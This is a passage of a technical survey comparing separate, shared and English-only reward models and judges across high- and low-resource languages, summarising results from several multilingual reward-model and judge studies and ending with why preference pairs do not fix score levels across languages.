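Extra parameters can also remove the conflict. With a third weight that applied to length only in language B, the model could learn to prefer long answers in A and short ones in B. Real reward models have some room to do this because they have billions of parameters and can usually recognize the language of a text, though a small model trained on many languages has less. The reward-model experiments below did not measure gradients, so conflict is only a possible explanation for the losses they found.

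### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers described interference between languages years before they applied the idea to reward models. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) traces the "curse of multilinguality" to a 2020 paper by Conneau and colleagues on pretraining one model in many languages. The curse is that, at a fixed model size, covering more languages can make the model worse in those with the most data. This is negative interference, which some researchers call negative transfer. *MGhana-ST* (Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2019 and 2020 for the same tension between useful and harmful sharing across languages.

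A result about pretraining may not carry over to reward models. A reward model only has to learn which answers are better, and this probably takes far less capacity than fitting the vocabulary, grammar and much of the factual knowledge of every language into one network, as pretraining does.

A joint model can also do worse on a language just because it was trained on fewer examples in that language. If an experiment keeps the total at 100,000 examples and goes from one language to ten, each language gets an average of 10,000. Dhaliwal and colleagues make this criticism of earlier fine-tuning studies that replaced English data with data in other languages. Performance in English fell in those studies, but either the model's limited capacity or the missing English data could have been the cause.

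The alternative is to keep the number of examples per language constant, but then a gain could come from the larger total number of examples. That is still a fair comparison for a developer who already has the data and wants to know how best to use it. It is less useful for finding out why sharing helps.

### Separate and shared reward models for mathematics

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, ran the most direct comparison of the designs. They trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The training data mark each step as correct or incorrect, so there are no preference pairs. For a solution with $K$ steps, the loss is

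$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and $r_i$ is the model's estimated probability that the step is correct. The score of a solution is the average over its steps, so a solution with steps rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.7.

Wang, Wu and colleagues combined two English datasets, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, with about 850,000 examples between them, and machine-translated them into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, they trained a separate reward model for each of the seven languages and a shared one on all seven. They also used the English model as a single-source reward model for every language.

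In the reward model test, three language models wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 hard problems machine-translated for the test, and MGSM, a set of 250 school-level problems translated by people. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over the seven training languages.

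| Problems | Model that wrote the solutions | Separate reward models | English reward model | Shared reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B-math | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 |
| MGSM | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| MGSM | Llama-3.1-8B-math | 81.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
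| MGSM | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 80.5 | 79.0 | 80.5 |

Averaged over the seven languages, the shared model was never worse than the separate ones in any of the six test settings (three solution-writing models, each with two sets of problems), but its mean advantage was only about 0.6 percentage points. Across the 42 comparisons for individual languages, it scored higher in 27, lower in 13 and the same in 2. The gain of up to 1.5 points that Wang, Wu and colleagues report in their introduction comes from the most favourable setting.

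The results for English and Swahili depend on the benchmark. On MGSM, the shared model did worse than the separate one in both languages with all three solution-writing models, by 1.2 to 2.0 points in English and 2.0 to 2.8 in Swahili. On MATH500, it did better in both languages with all three. One MGSM problem is worth 0.4 points, so each loss amounts to three to seven problems and could be due to chance, as could many of the gains. Neither benchmark alone is enough to conclude that sharing helps or harms the language with the most or the least data.

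The shared reward model had a much clearer advantage over the English one in Swahili. On MGSM with solutions from Llama, the English reward model reached 50.4%, the shared one 59.6% and the Swahili one 62.4%. When the other two models wrote the solutions, the shared reward model was also far closer to the Swahili one than to the English one. A developer who wants a single reward model would therefore do much better in Swahili by training it on all the languages than on English alone.

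The shared model also did slightly better than the English one in Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai, which neither was trained on. Averaged over these four languages, its lead ranged from −0.1 to 3.7 points across the six combinations of benchmark and solution-writing model. Separate models cannot offer this advantage, since a language without training data has no model of its own.

Wang, Wu and colleagues do not state whether they matched the total amount of training data in this comparison. In a further experiment, they divided a fixed total evenly among one to seven languages. The average MGSM score over all 11 test languages rose up to five training languages, then stopped improving. They attribute the plateau to the falling number of examples per language. Part of the earlier rise is expected, because a reward model trained on one language is used on ten others it has not trained on,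 and each added language reduces that number. The experiment shows how widely to spread a fixed amount of training data to cover many languages, but it does not compare the shared models with separate ones.

They also varied the share of English in the mixture and divided the rest evenly among the other six languages. Even 1% English improved the results noticeably, and most of the gain came before English reached half of the data. Accuracy fell slightly beyond that point, though 70% English still did better than English alone. A developer with mostly English data could therefore benefit from adding a smaller amount of data in other languages.

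All the training data are translations of the same English problems and labels. This favours a shared model because cultural differences in what people consider a good answer do not arise. The experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter reward model can handle seven languages without a general loss of accuracy on a task where the standard is the same in every language.

Wang, Wu and colleagues used the shared reward model to train a policy with PPO, which raised the policy's average MGSM score from 56.2% to 58.0%. They did not train policies with the separate reward models, so their results provide less evidence about how the two approaches compare for policy training.

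For ordinary reward models, the closest evidence comes from the two-language mixtures described earlier. In tests by Wu and colleagues and by Wu and Choudhury, adding a second language usually helped or made little difference.

### Judges trained on English, Spanish and Basque

Zubiaga and colleagues trained separate judges on English, Spanish and Basque, and shared judges on all three languages together. They did this with each of three 8-billion-parameter base models. The English data was the Feedback Collection, a dataset of about 100,000 answers with scores and explanations that GPT models had generated. They translated it into Spanish and Basque with 70-billion-parameter models.

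Their main test was RECON, a set of 500 items translated into the same languages. They measured the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The table gives averages over the three base models.

| Training language | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
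| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |
| None | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |

Compared with the judge trained on the test language, the shared judge was better in Basque (0.766 against 0.724), slightly better in Spanish (0.785 against 0.771) and worse in English (0.793 against 0.840). Averaged over the three languages, the shared judge scored 0.781 and the separate judges 0.778, so sharing hardly changed overall performance in this experiment. It mostly made performance more equal across the languages, while lowering it in English.

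The Basque gain and the English loss both appeared in all three base models, which is stronger evidence than the averages alone. The Spanish result is weaker because one base model got slightly worse. With 500 items, a single correlation near 0.77 has a margin of error of about 0.036, though comparing two judges on the same items is more precise.

| Base model | English: separate, shared | Spanish: separate, shared | Basque: separate, shared |
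|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.838, 0.802 | 0.787, 0.783 | 0.728, 0.760 |
| Latxa-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.859, 0.836 | 0.787, 0.816 | 0.761, 0.805 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.825, 0.741 | 0.740, 0.757 | 0.683, 0.732 |

Of the three base models, Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, lost the least in English and gained the most in Spanish. It was also the only one for which the shared judge had a clearly higher average than the separate judges. This fits the idea that languages interfere less when the base model already handles all of them, but three models are only weak evidence for it.

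Zubiaga and colleagues also compared translating the training data with starting from a base model that knows the language. Latxa, the base model that knows Basque, scored 0.760 in Basque after training on English data, while the general Llama model scored 0.717 after training on Basque data. Their detailed results give 0.765 and 0.683 for what appear to be the same two judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Latxa leads in both versions. In the detailed results, Latxa does about as well in Basque after training on English (0.765) as on Basque (0.761), and training on all three languages raises its score to 0.805. For a language like Basque, the choice of base model may therefore matter more than the language of the judge's training data, and training on several languages together can improve the result further.

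Applying this to reward models calls for caution. The combined training set was three times as large, and Zubiaga and colleagues did not train a shared judge on a set of the original size. The English loss is harder to attribute to the amount of data, because the shared judge was trained on the same English examples as the English judge. It may reflect real interference, or a training length that suited the mixture better than English. They kept the version of each judge with the lowest validation loss, and the best version for the mixture may not have been the best for English.

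The separate Basque judge trained on English instructions as well as Basque text. Zubiaga and colleagues found that judges worked better when the scoring rubrics and general instructions stayed in English, so they translated only the user's request and the answer. A judge trained entirely in Basque might have done worse, which would make the gain from sharing look larger.

GPT-4o wrote each test answer to deserve a particular score, so the reference scores did not come from people either. The procedure was similar to the one used for the training data. A high correlation shows that the judge has learned this procedure, but does not necessarily mean that it agrees with Basque readers.

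The judges did much worse on FLASK, a benchmark with human scores that follows a different procedure. After joint training, a Latxa judge with 70 billion parameters had correlations of 0.440 in English, 0.350 in Spanish and 0.336 in Basque, all lower than the same model had without this training. The size of the decline is unclear because the paper gives both 0.594 and 0.524 for the untrained model in English. Smaller judges improved with training but remained weaker than the large untrained model. Zubiaga and colleagues found no training mixture that was clearly best on this test, so the advantage of joint training for Basque may not extend to data unlike the training set.

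Other projects have released judges trained on many languages, including M-Prometheus and mR3. In Zubiaga and colleagues' tests on RECON, M-Prometheus scored 0.689 in Basque, compared with 0.588 for Prometheus 2, an earlier judge from a line of work focused on English. The two scored almost the same in English. We would expect this pattern if training in several languages helps, but the judges come from different projects and may differ in other ways. A good score for a shared judge also does not show how well separate judges would have done with the same base model and data.

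### Combining datasets with different preferences

Joint training can also hurt performance because the datasets reflect different annotation habits, as in the HelpSteer3-Preference experiments. Wang and colleagues trained the two reward models described earlier, one on English data and one on data in 13 other languages, and a third on all the data. They then repeated the comparison with generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The table shows accuracy in percent on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which are both in English.

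| Training data | Number-output, RM-Bench | Number-output, JudgeBench | Generative, RM-Bench | Generative, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| 13 other languages | 82.4 | 69.4 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| Both | 78.5 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

Among the models that output a number, the one trained on all the data did worse than the other two on both benchmarks. Adding about 8,000 non-English samples to about 32,400 English ones lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 4.8 on JudgeBench.

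Something other than language may explain this apparent negative interference. The annotators for the English and non-English data worked for different companies, and those working on the English data more often called one answer clearly better. The prompts also differed. The English data included separate collections of science and programming tasks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the non-English prompts were easier.

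The two separate reward models also differed in how easily a long wrong answer misled them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why the combined model did worse. This resembles the two-weight example, with annotation style in place of language. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, in which the worse answer has the advantage in length or formatting, the combined model scored 71.9%, close to the English model's 71.1% and far below the non-English model's 80.0%. The larger English portion of the data therefore seems to have determined how the combined model treated style.

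The drop was much smaller for the generative models. The one trained on all the data had the best JudgeBench score and was almost level with the English one on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that writing a critique helps a model adapt to the different parts of the data. The different base model could also be part of the reason, since they built the generative versions on a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model instead of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

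All the tests were in English, so these results don't show whether combining data would help users of the 13 other languages. They do show that adding preference data in more languages can make a reward model worse, even one with 70 billion parameters. Before attributing the decline to the languages, a developer should check whether the annotators followed the same instructions and how strongly each dataset favours long answers. A cleaner experiment would have one group of bilingual annotators judge comparable answers in both languages.

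### Model size and the number of languages

If limited capacity causes interference, it should be worst in small models trained on many languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues tested this in 220 training runs, though none of them trained a reward model. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. The two tasks were solving school mathematics problems and API calling, in which the model reads a request and writes the correct software command with all its arguments.

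Each added language contributed the same number of translated examples. The English data stayed the same, so a fall in English accuracy could not result from having fewer English examples. The mixtures contained up to ten languages, with several combinations for some intermediate sizes.

Training on English and one other language improved English accuracy in 75% of comparisons, with median gains of 0.9 percentage points in API calling and 3.4 in mathematics. In the added language, the median gains over English-only training were about 9 points in API calling and 8 in mathematics. With more languages, accuracy generally kept rising in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili and levelled off in high-resource ones.

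Only the smallest model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, showed a clear decline as training languages were added. Its API calling improved with up to four training languages when tested in high-resource languages, and up to five when tested in low-resource ones, then got slightly worse. The same model showed no such decline in mathematics, and the larger models showed none in API calling. This supports the capacity explanation, but also suggests that the limit depends on the task. For models above 1 billion parameters, Dhaliwal and colleagues found little evidence that adding languages, up to ten, reduced performance.

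Dhaliwal and colleagues' English results differ from those of Zubiaga and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter judges all got worse in English after joint training. Both studies tested models of that size, translated the same examples into every language and kept the English data, so neither model size nor the amount of English data explains the difference. The tasks differed, though, and Dhaliwal and colleagues started with models that had only been pretrained, while Zubiaga and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters. It is therefore risky to assume that a reward model will keep its English accuracy just because a model of the same size did so on another task.

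Speech models are a loose analogy for reward models, and results from training them on several languages together are mixed. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, trained a speech recognizer with about 0.6 billion parameters on 50 languages and found that only 8 of them did better with joint training than alone. In speech translation, Acquaye and colleagues found no benefit from joint training for any of four Ghanaian language varieties, although a single earlier run had suggested gains for three of them.

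The apparent gains in the Ghanaian experiment disappeared when Acquaye and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds, because the results of models trained on a single variety differed greatly between runs. Some of the reward-model differences could also be due to chance. Wang, Wu and colleagues report one result for each trained model, as do Zubiaga and colleagues, and many of their differences between separate and shared training are only a point or two. Consistent results across several base models or solution-writing models make chance a less likely explanation, but repeated training runs would be a better test.

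## Accuracy in high-resource and low-resource languages

Most reward models are a few percentage points less accurate in widely written languages such as French and Chinese than in English. The loss is usually larger in low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data to train on. In one 2024 experiment, a shared reward model trained on ten languages did no better than chance in the five low-resource ones. Training data in a language can narrow its gap with English, but the base model's ability in that language often matters more. Few of these studies compare separate reward models with a shared one.

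### The M-RewardBench benchmark

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench to test reward models in 23 languages other than English. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts and answers from RewardBench, the English benchmark that Hong and colleagues also translated. People then checked the translations and removed coding tasks that translate badly and items that make little sense outside English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

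The benchmark has 2,869 preference pairs in each language: 296 for ordinary chat, 407 for harder chat, 736 for safety and 1,430 for reasoning. A model's score is its pairwise accuracy, weighted by the number of prompts in each part. The published list has 22 languages, and the count of 23 probably includes Chinese twice, once for each script. A separate part tests whether models can pick the better of two translations between English and either German or Chinese.

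To check whether the labels still held after translation, Gureja and colleagues showed a sample of pairs to native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. The speakers agreed with the original labels 80 to 87% of the time at first, and 94 to 98% after the researchers refined the data. Most disagreements were in the safety category, where a speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the speakers and updated the labels, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

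All the models did worse on average in the other languages than in English, but the size of the drop depended on the type of model. Language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3 points on average and at most 6. Models that output a number and DPO-trained models used as reward models lost more than 8 points on average and at worst 13 or more. The table shows the drop by task, in percentage points, for the ten models with the best multilingual scores. The first row averages seven of them.

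| Model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven prompted judges | 1.7 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (number output) | 20.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B (number output) | 10.3 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO (DPO-trained) | 20.4 | 2.3 | 11.5 | −1.0 |

Accuracy fell least on reasoning, probably because numbers and code look much the same in every language. It fell most in ordinary chat, where the three models trained on preference data lost 10 to 21 points and the judges lost less than 3. Model size does not fully explain this difference, since Gemma 2 9B, a judge about as large as the trained models, lost only 0.6 points. Training on mostly English preferences may have made the trained models rely on features of English answers, but they also started from different base models, so the comparison cannot show this.

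Part of the gap comes from the quality of the test's translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation model, accuracy fell by a further 1 to 3 points. They tested monolingual and multilingual reward models, but no two that differed only in their training languages. M-RewardBench therefore measures the size of the gap but doesn't show whether separate or shared training would reduce it.

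These scores are now mostly of historical interest, since newer reward models such as the one in *CroCo* do better.

### Resource level, language family and script

Gureja and colleagues grouped the languages by how much data exists for them, using a published scale on which class 5 has the most. Accuracy tended to be higher for languages with more data. It was about 67.5% for the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families and about 62.5% for the Afro-Asiatic and Turkic ones. Accuracy was also higher for languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script, at nearly 67.5%, than for those in other scripts.

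These groupings overlap, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The next table gives the average over all 23 models in the detailed results for nine of the languages.

| Language | Resource class | Family | Script | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 4 | Indo-European | Latin | 70.5 |
| Indonesian | 3 | Austronesian | Latin | 68.6 |
| Romanian | 3 | Indo-European | Latin | 68.6 |
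| Ukrainian | 3 | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 68.4 |
| Arabic | 3 | Afro-Asiatic | Arabic | 66.1 |
| Greek | 3 | Indo-European | Greek | 65.0 |
| Hindi | 4 | Indo-European | Devanagari | 64.7 |
| Hebrew | 3 | Afro-Asiatic | Hebrew | 64.4 |
| Persian | 4 | Indo-European | Arabic | 64.1 |

Hindi and Persian have more data than Indonesian, Romanian and Ukrainian according to the scale, but the models were about 4 points less accurate in them. Family does not explain the pattern either, since Greek, Hindi and Persian are all Indo-European. Script fits these nine languages better, though Turkish uses the Latin alphabet and averages only 65.6%. A general resource class also says little about how much text in a language a particular base model saw in pretraining. (The paper's own summary gives slightly different figures, with Portuguese highest at 68.7% and Arabic lowest at 62.8%.)

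The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Tülu 2.5 13B, a reward model that outputs a number, scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, so it would be a reasonable choice for Portuguese but close to useless for Hindi.

M-RewardBench cannot show how accurate reward models are in low-resource languages, because its language list classes every language as high-resource or mid-resource. These labels vary between studies. Turkish and Vietnamese are high-resource in this list, but other researchers class them as mid-resource.

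### Bengali and Kazakh

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language judges, which pick the better of two answers to a question about an image. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, covers the languages of M-RewardBench plus Bengali, which they class as mid-resource, and Kazakh, which they class as low-resource. Almost all of the 22 models they tested are general-purpose models that work from a prompt, so the results mainly show how well current base models can judge in each language.

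The researchers translated an English benchmark with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, producing about 31,000 items, or roughly 1,250 per language. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the judges.

| Judge | English | Bengali | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 66.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 59.8 | 58.5 |
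| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 57.7 | 53.3 |

Most models scored lowest in Kazakh, but the drop from English ranged from about 1 point for GPT-5 to nearly 9 for InternVL. The open models' Bengali scores fell between their English and Kazakh scores. On a second translated dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.2% in English, 56.4% in Bengali and 52.1% in Kazakh, where it did hardly better than guessing. The GPT-5 result shows that a strong enough model need not lose much accuracy in a low-resource language.

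Laskar and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B as a shared judge on about 100,000 multilingual preference examples. The fine-tuned model scored 14 points higher than the untrained model when both gave a verdict without reasoning, and 10 points higher than the untrained model with reasoning. The researchers report only these overall gains, so the improvement in Bengali and Kazakh is unknown. They also did not fine-tune a judge on English alone or on Kazakh alone. The experiment therefore shows that preference training helps across many languages on average, but not that pooling the languages caused the improvement.

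Poor machine translation makes the accuracy gap between languages look larger. When Laskar and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as translators, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. Good machine translation can make the gap look smaller. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same reading and inference questions translated by people and by a language model. The models did better on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, probably because a language model's translation stays closer to the English original than text written by a person. For Tamil reading comprehension, the gap to English shrank from 15.3 to 6.2 points. Real Kazakh conversations may therefore be harder to judge than MM-JudgeBench suggests.

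### A shared reward model at chance level

The most direct evidence on shared reward models in low-resource languages comes from one of the earliest studies, *The Language Barrier* (2024). Shen, Tan and colleagues first translated harmful requests and sent them to GPT-4. Among the answers that addressed the request, 25 to 38% were harmful in each of nine low-resource languages, compared with 0 to 2% in each of nine high-resource ones.

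To test whether preference training could fix this, the researchers translated HH-RLHF, an English dataset of human preferences, with a small version of the translation model NLLB. The resulting data covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Khalkha Mongolian). They pooled the preference pairs from all ten languages and trained one shared reward model with the usual pairwise loss.

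The reward model's accuracy averaged 63.3% in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. A method for strengthening reward models with additional contrasting examples raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. Every language had a translated copy of the same preference data, so a lack of preference pairs cannot explain the difference. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the base model's pretraining data, which they say included too little text in the low-resource languages for the model to interpret the answers. Bad translation is another possible cause. If the translator garbled the Kamba or Igbo text, the training pairs may have contained little information about which answer was better.

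They then used the reward model and PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had already fine-tuned on safe answers in all the languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers among those that addressed a harmful request.

| Policy | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before either step | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After fine-tuning on safe answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
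| After further training with the shared reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 |

Training with the reward model left the policy less safe than fine-tuning alone and removed most of the improvement in the low-resource languages. Harmful answers also became more common in the high-resource languages, where the reward model did better than chance, so low accuracy in Hausa or Kamba cannot fully explain why the method failed. A reward model with 63% accuracy may be too weak to train against.

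The figures for the low-resource languages are also less certain than they look. About three quarters of the final policy's answers in those languages were irrelevant, and the harmful rate leaves these out. The researchers also translated the answers back into English before GPT-4 classified them, which adds another source of error.

Two further comparisons help test the pretraining explanation. Shen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on safe answers with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that had received extra pretraining in many languages. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than with plain Llama 2 in both low-resource and high-resource languages, which shows a small general benefit but no special benefit for low-resource languages. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 did much better, with harmful rates of 35.6% in high-resource languages and 57.0% in low-resource ones. Better preference training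 can therefore improve safety in low-resource languages even without a new base model, though Meta did not publish which languages its safety data covered.

The study does not show that sharing caused the reward model's failure. Shen and colleagues also ran preference training in English alone, which improved the policy, but they report reward-model accuracy only for the shared model. A separate Hausa reward model could have failed in the same way, because it would have started from the same base model and learned from the same possibly faulty translations.

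### How much data in the target language helps

A developer with mostly English data may want to know how many examples in a low-resource language are worth collecting. Du and colleagues varied this number, but they trained decision models rather than reward models.

A decision model is a language model fine-tuned to choose among given options and return a probability for each. A company might use one to decide which tool an AI system should call, or whether a request is harmful. The model receives context, a question and the options, and software acts on the probabilities without anyone reading the output.

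A decision model's training objective is close to that of a reward model. With two options, it is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model's scores for the correct and wrong options in place of the two reward scores. However, a decision model reads all the options together, while a reward model usually scores each answer separately. Most of its questions also have a correct answer, such as the topic of a text, whereas preference pairs often depend on taste.

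Du and colleagues fine-tuned three base models of about 30 billion parameters on 24,000 examples each. One version used only English examples, and the others replaced 2,000 or 8,000 of them with examples in one other language. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was in that language than in English.

| Base model | Language | 0 examples | 2,000 examples | 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
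| Qwen3.8 | Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | Thai | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | Vietnamese | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | Indonesian | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Tamil | 15.3 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 | Tamil | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 | Swahili | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

The data helped most where the gap was large. With Qwen3.8, the first 2,000 Tamil examples narrowed the gap by 5.7 points, and the next 6,000 narrowed it by only 2.0 more. Vietnamese and Indonesian gained about 1 point or less, which is within the 1.5 points that Du and colleagues treat as noise. Replacing English examples did not noticeably reduce English accuracy, so the Tamil data had little downside apart from the work of collecting it.

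The choice of base model mattered more than the training data. After training on English alone, Gemma 4 was only 4.6 points worse in Tamil than in English, and adding Tamil examples did not improve it. Qwen3.8 was still 11.9 points worse in Tamil after training on 8,000 Tamil examples. Before any fine-tuning, the gap was already 3.9 points for Gemma 4 and 21.4 for Qwen3.8. The Basque judges described earlier showed a similar pattern.

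Fine-tuning may be able to narrow the gap between languages more than it did in these experiments. Two publicly released decision models built on Qwen3.5 are on average only 4.6 points worse in Tamil than in English, compared with 16.3 points for the untrained base. When Du and colleagues used twelve times as much data, the gap was still 9.6 points. The developers of the released models have not disclosed their training data, so it is unclear why their gap is smaller.

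Another set of runs comes closer to comparing single-source and shared training. With Qwen3.8, the Tamil gap was 19.6 points after training on English alone. It fell to 16.6 when half of the 24,000 examples came from other languages but none were in Tamil or Swahili, and to 14.4 when the mixture included those two. Tamil thus benefited from positive transfer from other languages, and data in Tamil itself helped further. These runs did not include a model trained only on Tamil, so they do not show whether a separate model would have done better still.

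Training on English data can help or harm accuracy in a lower-resource language, depending on the task. When Du and colleagues added English mathematics problems to the training set, accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 55.7% to 84.3%, with no Tamil mathematics in training. But English examples of judging whether a passage is relevant to a question lowered Tamil accuracy on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%, while English accuracy changed by less than 3 points. English examples of toxic text did not improve toxicity detection in either language. A developer who checks only average accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss.

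For reward models, these results suggest trying a few thousand preference pairs in each language where the current model is weak, and collecting fewer in languages where it already does well. The amounts may not apply to reward models, because judging which of two long answers is better is a different task from picking the right category. The dependence on the base model is more likely to apply, because it appeared before any task training.

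### A reward learned only in English

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding* tests a single-source design in high-resource languages. The reward comes from the probability ratios of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on English preferences. The paper compares this reward's choices with GPT-4o's on 100 pairs of answers per language.

| How the answers were scored | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
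| English reward, prompt in English | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| English reward, prompt in the answer's language | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| English reward, answer translated into English | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Reward model trained on multilingual user preferences | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

The figures are percentages of agreement. The same English reward reached 71% on English answers. Giving the model an English version of the prompt improved agreement in all four languages. Translating the answers into English lowered agreement to about chance, possibly because the Llama model distorted them when it translated them itself.

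With an English prompt, the English reward did about as well as the multilingual reward model in Spanish and Russian, and better in German and French. The comparison favours the English reward, because each pair consisted of the answers it had scored highest and lowest for a prompt. With 100 pairs per language, each figure also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The multilingual reward model had a different base model and different preference data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared training.

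The comparison with GPT-4o did not cover low-resource languages, although the same researchers evaluated trained policies in Bengali, Swahili and Thai. There is reason to expect the reward to be less accurate in these languages, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to an answer before and after English preference training. If the model has learned very little Swahili, those probabilities may have little to do with whether a Swahili answer is good, and an English prompt cannot fully make up for this.

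### Which designs have evidence at each resource level

The next table shows where experiments, including those from earlier sections, have tested each design. "Ordinary pairs" means preference pairs or ratings for general answers or summaries, not mathematics.

| Resource level | Separate | Shared | Single-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as German, Spanish and Chinese | Ordinary pairs, mathematics | Mathematics, and ordinary pairs in two-language mixtures | Ordinary pairs, mathematics |
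| Mid, such as Korean | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary pairs in two-language mixtures | Ordinary pairs |
| Low, such as Swahili, Basque and Hausa | Mathematics in Swahili, judges in Basque | Mathematics in Swahili, judges in Basque, ordinary pairs in Hausa and four other languages | Mathematics in Swahili, judges in Basque, ordinary use in Indian languages |

Developers choosing between separate and single-source models for high-resource languages can draw on several direct comparisons, but the results conflict. There is less evidence on shared models, because the only full comparison of all three designs was on mathematics.

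In the mathematics and judge experiments, adding data in a low-resource language worked better than training on English alone. Results were mixed on whether to pool that data with data from other languages. The shared judge did better in Basque, but the separate mathematics model did better in Swahili on one of two benchmarks. Nobody seems to have trained a separate reward model on ordinary preference pairs in a low-resource language and compared it with a shared one. The shared model that Shen and colleagues tested used Llama 2, which is much weaker in most languages than current base models. Repeating their experiment with a newer base model and preference data written by native speakers would show whether shared training still fails in languages such as Hausa and Igbo. Adaptation methods that need only about 100 preference pairs could make separate models practical in these languages too,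 but they also need a base model that understands the language.

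## Whether scores can be compared across languages

Pairwise accuracy only tests ranking within one prompt, but some uses of a reward model require scores that are comparable across languages. If a developer discards every answer that scores below 2.0, a score of 2.0 should mean the same quality in Hindi as in English. Training on preference pairs does not ensure this for separate reward models or for a shared one. Experiments have found that the scores of translated answers differ widely between languages, even where pairwise accuracy was high.

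### Why preference pairs do not fix the level of scores

As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves a stronger result, in which the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For any preference pair,

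$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = \big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The loss is therefore the same, and $r$ and $r'$ fit the preference data equally well.

The constant $c(x)$ can vary with the prompt's language, so it could be 0 for all English prompts and 4 for all Hindi ones. Separate reward models have this problem because nothing in training connects the English model's scores to the Hindi model's. A shared model has it too. Its training pairs normally consist of one prompt and two answers in the same language, so $c(x)$ cancels in every pair, and more pairs of this kind would not help.

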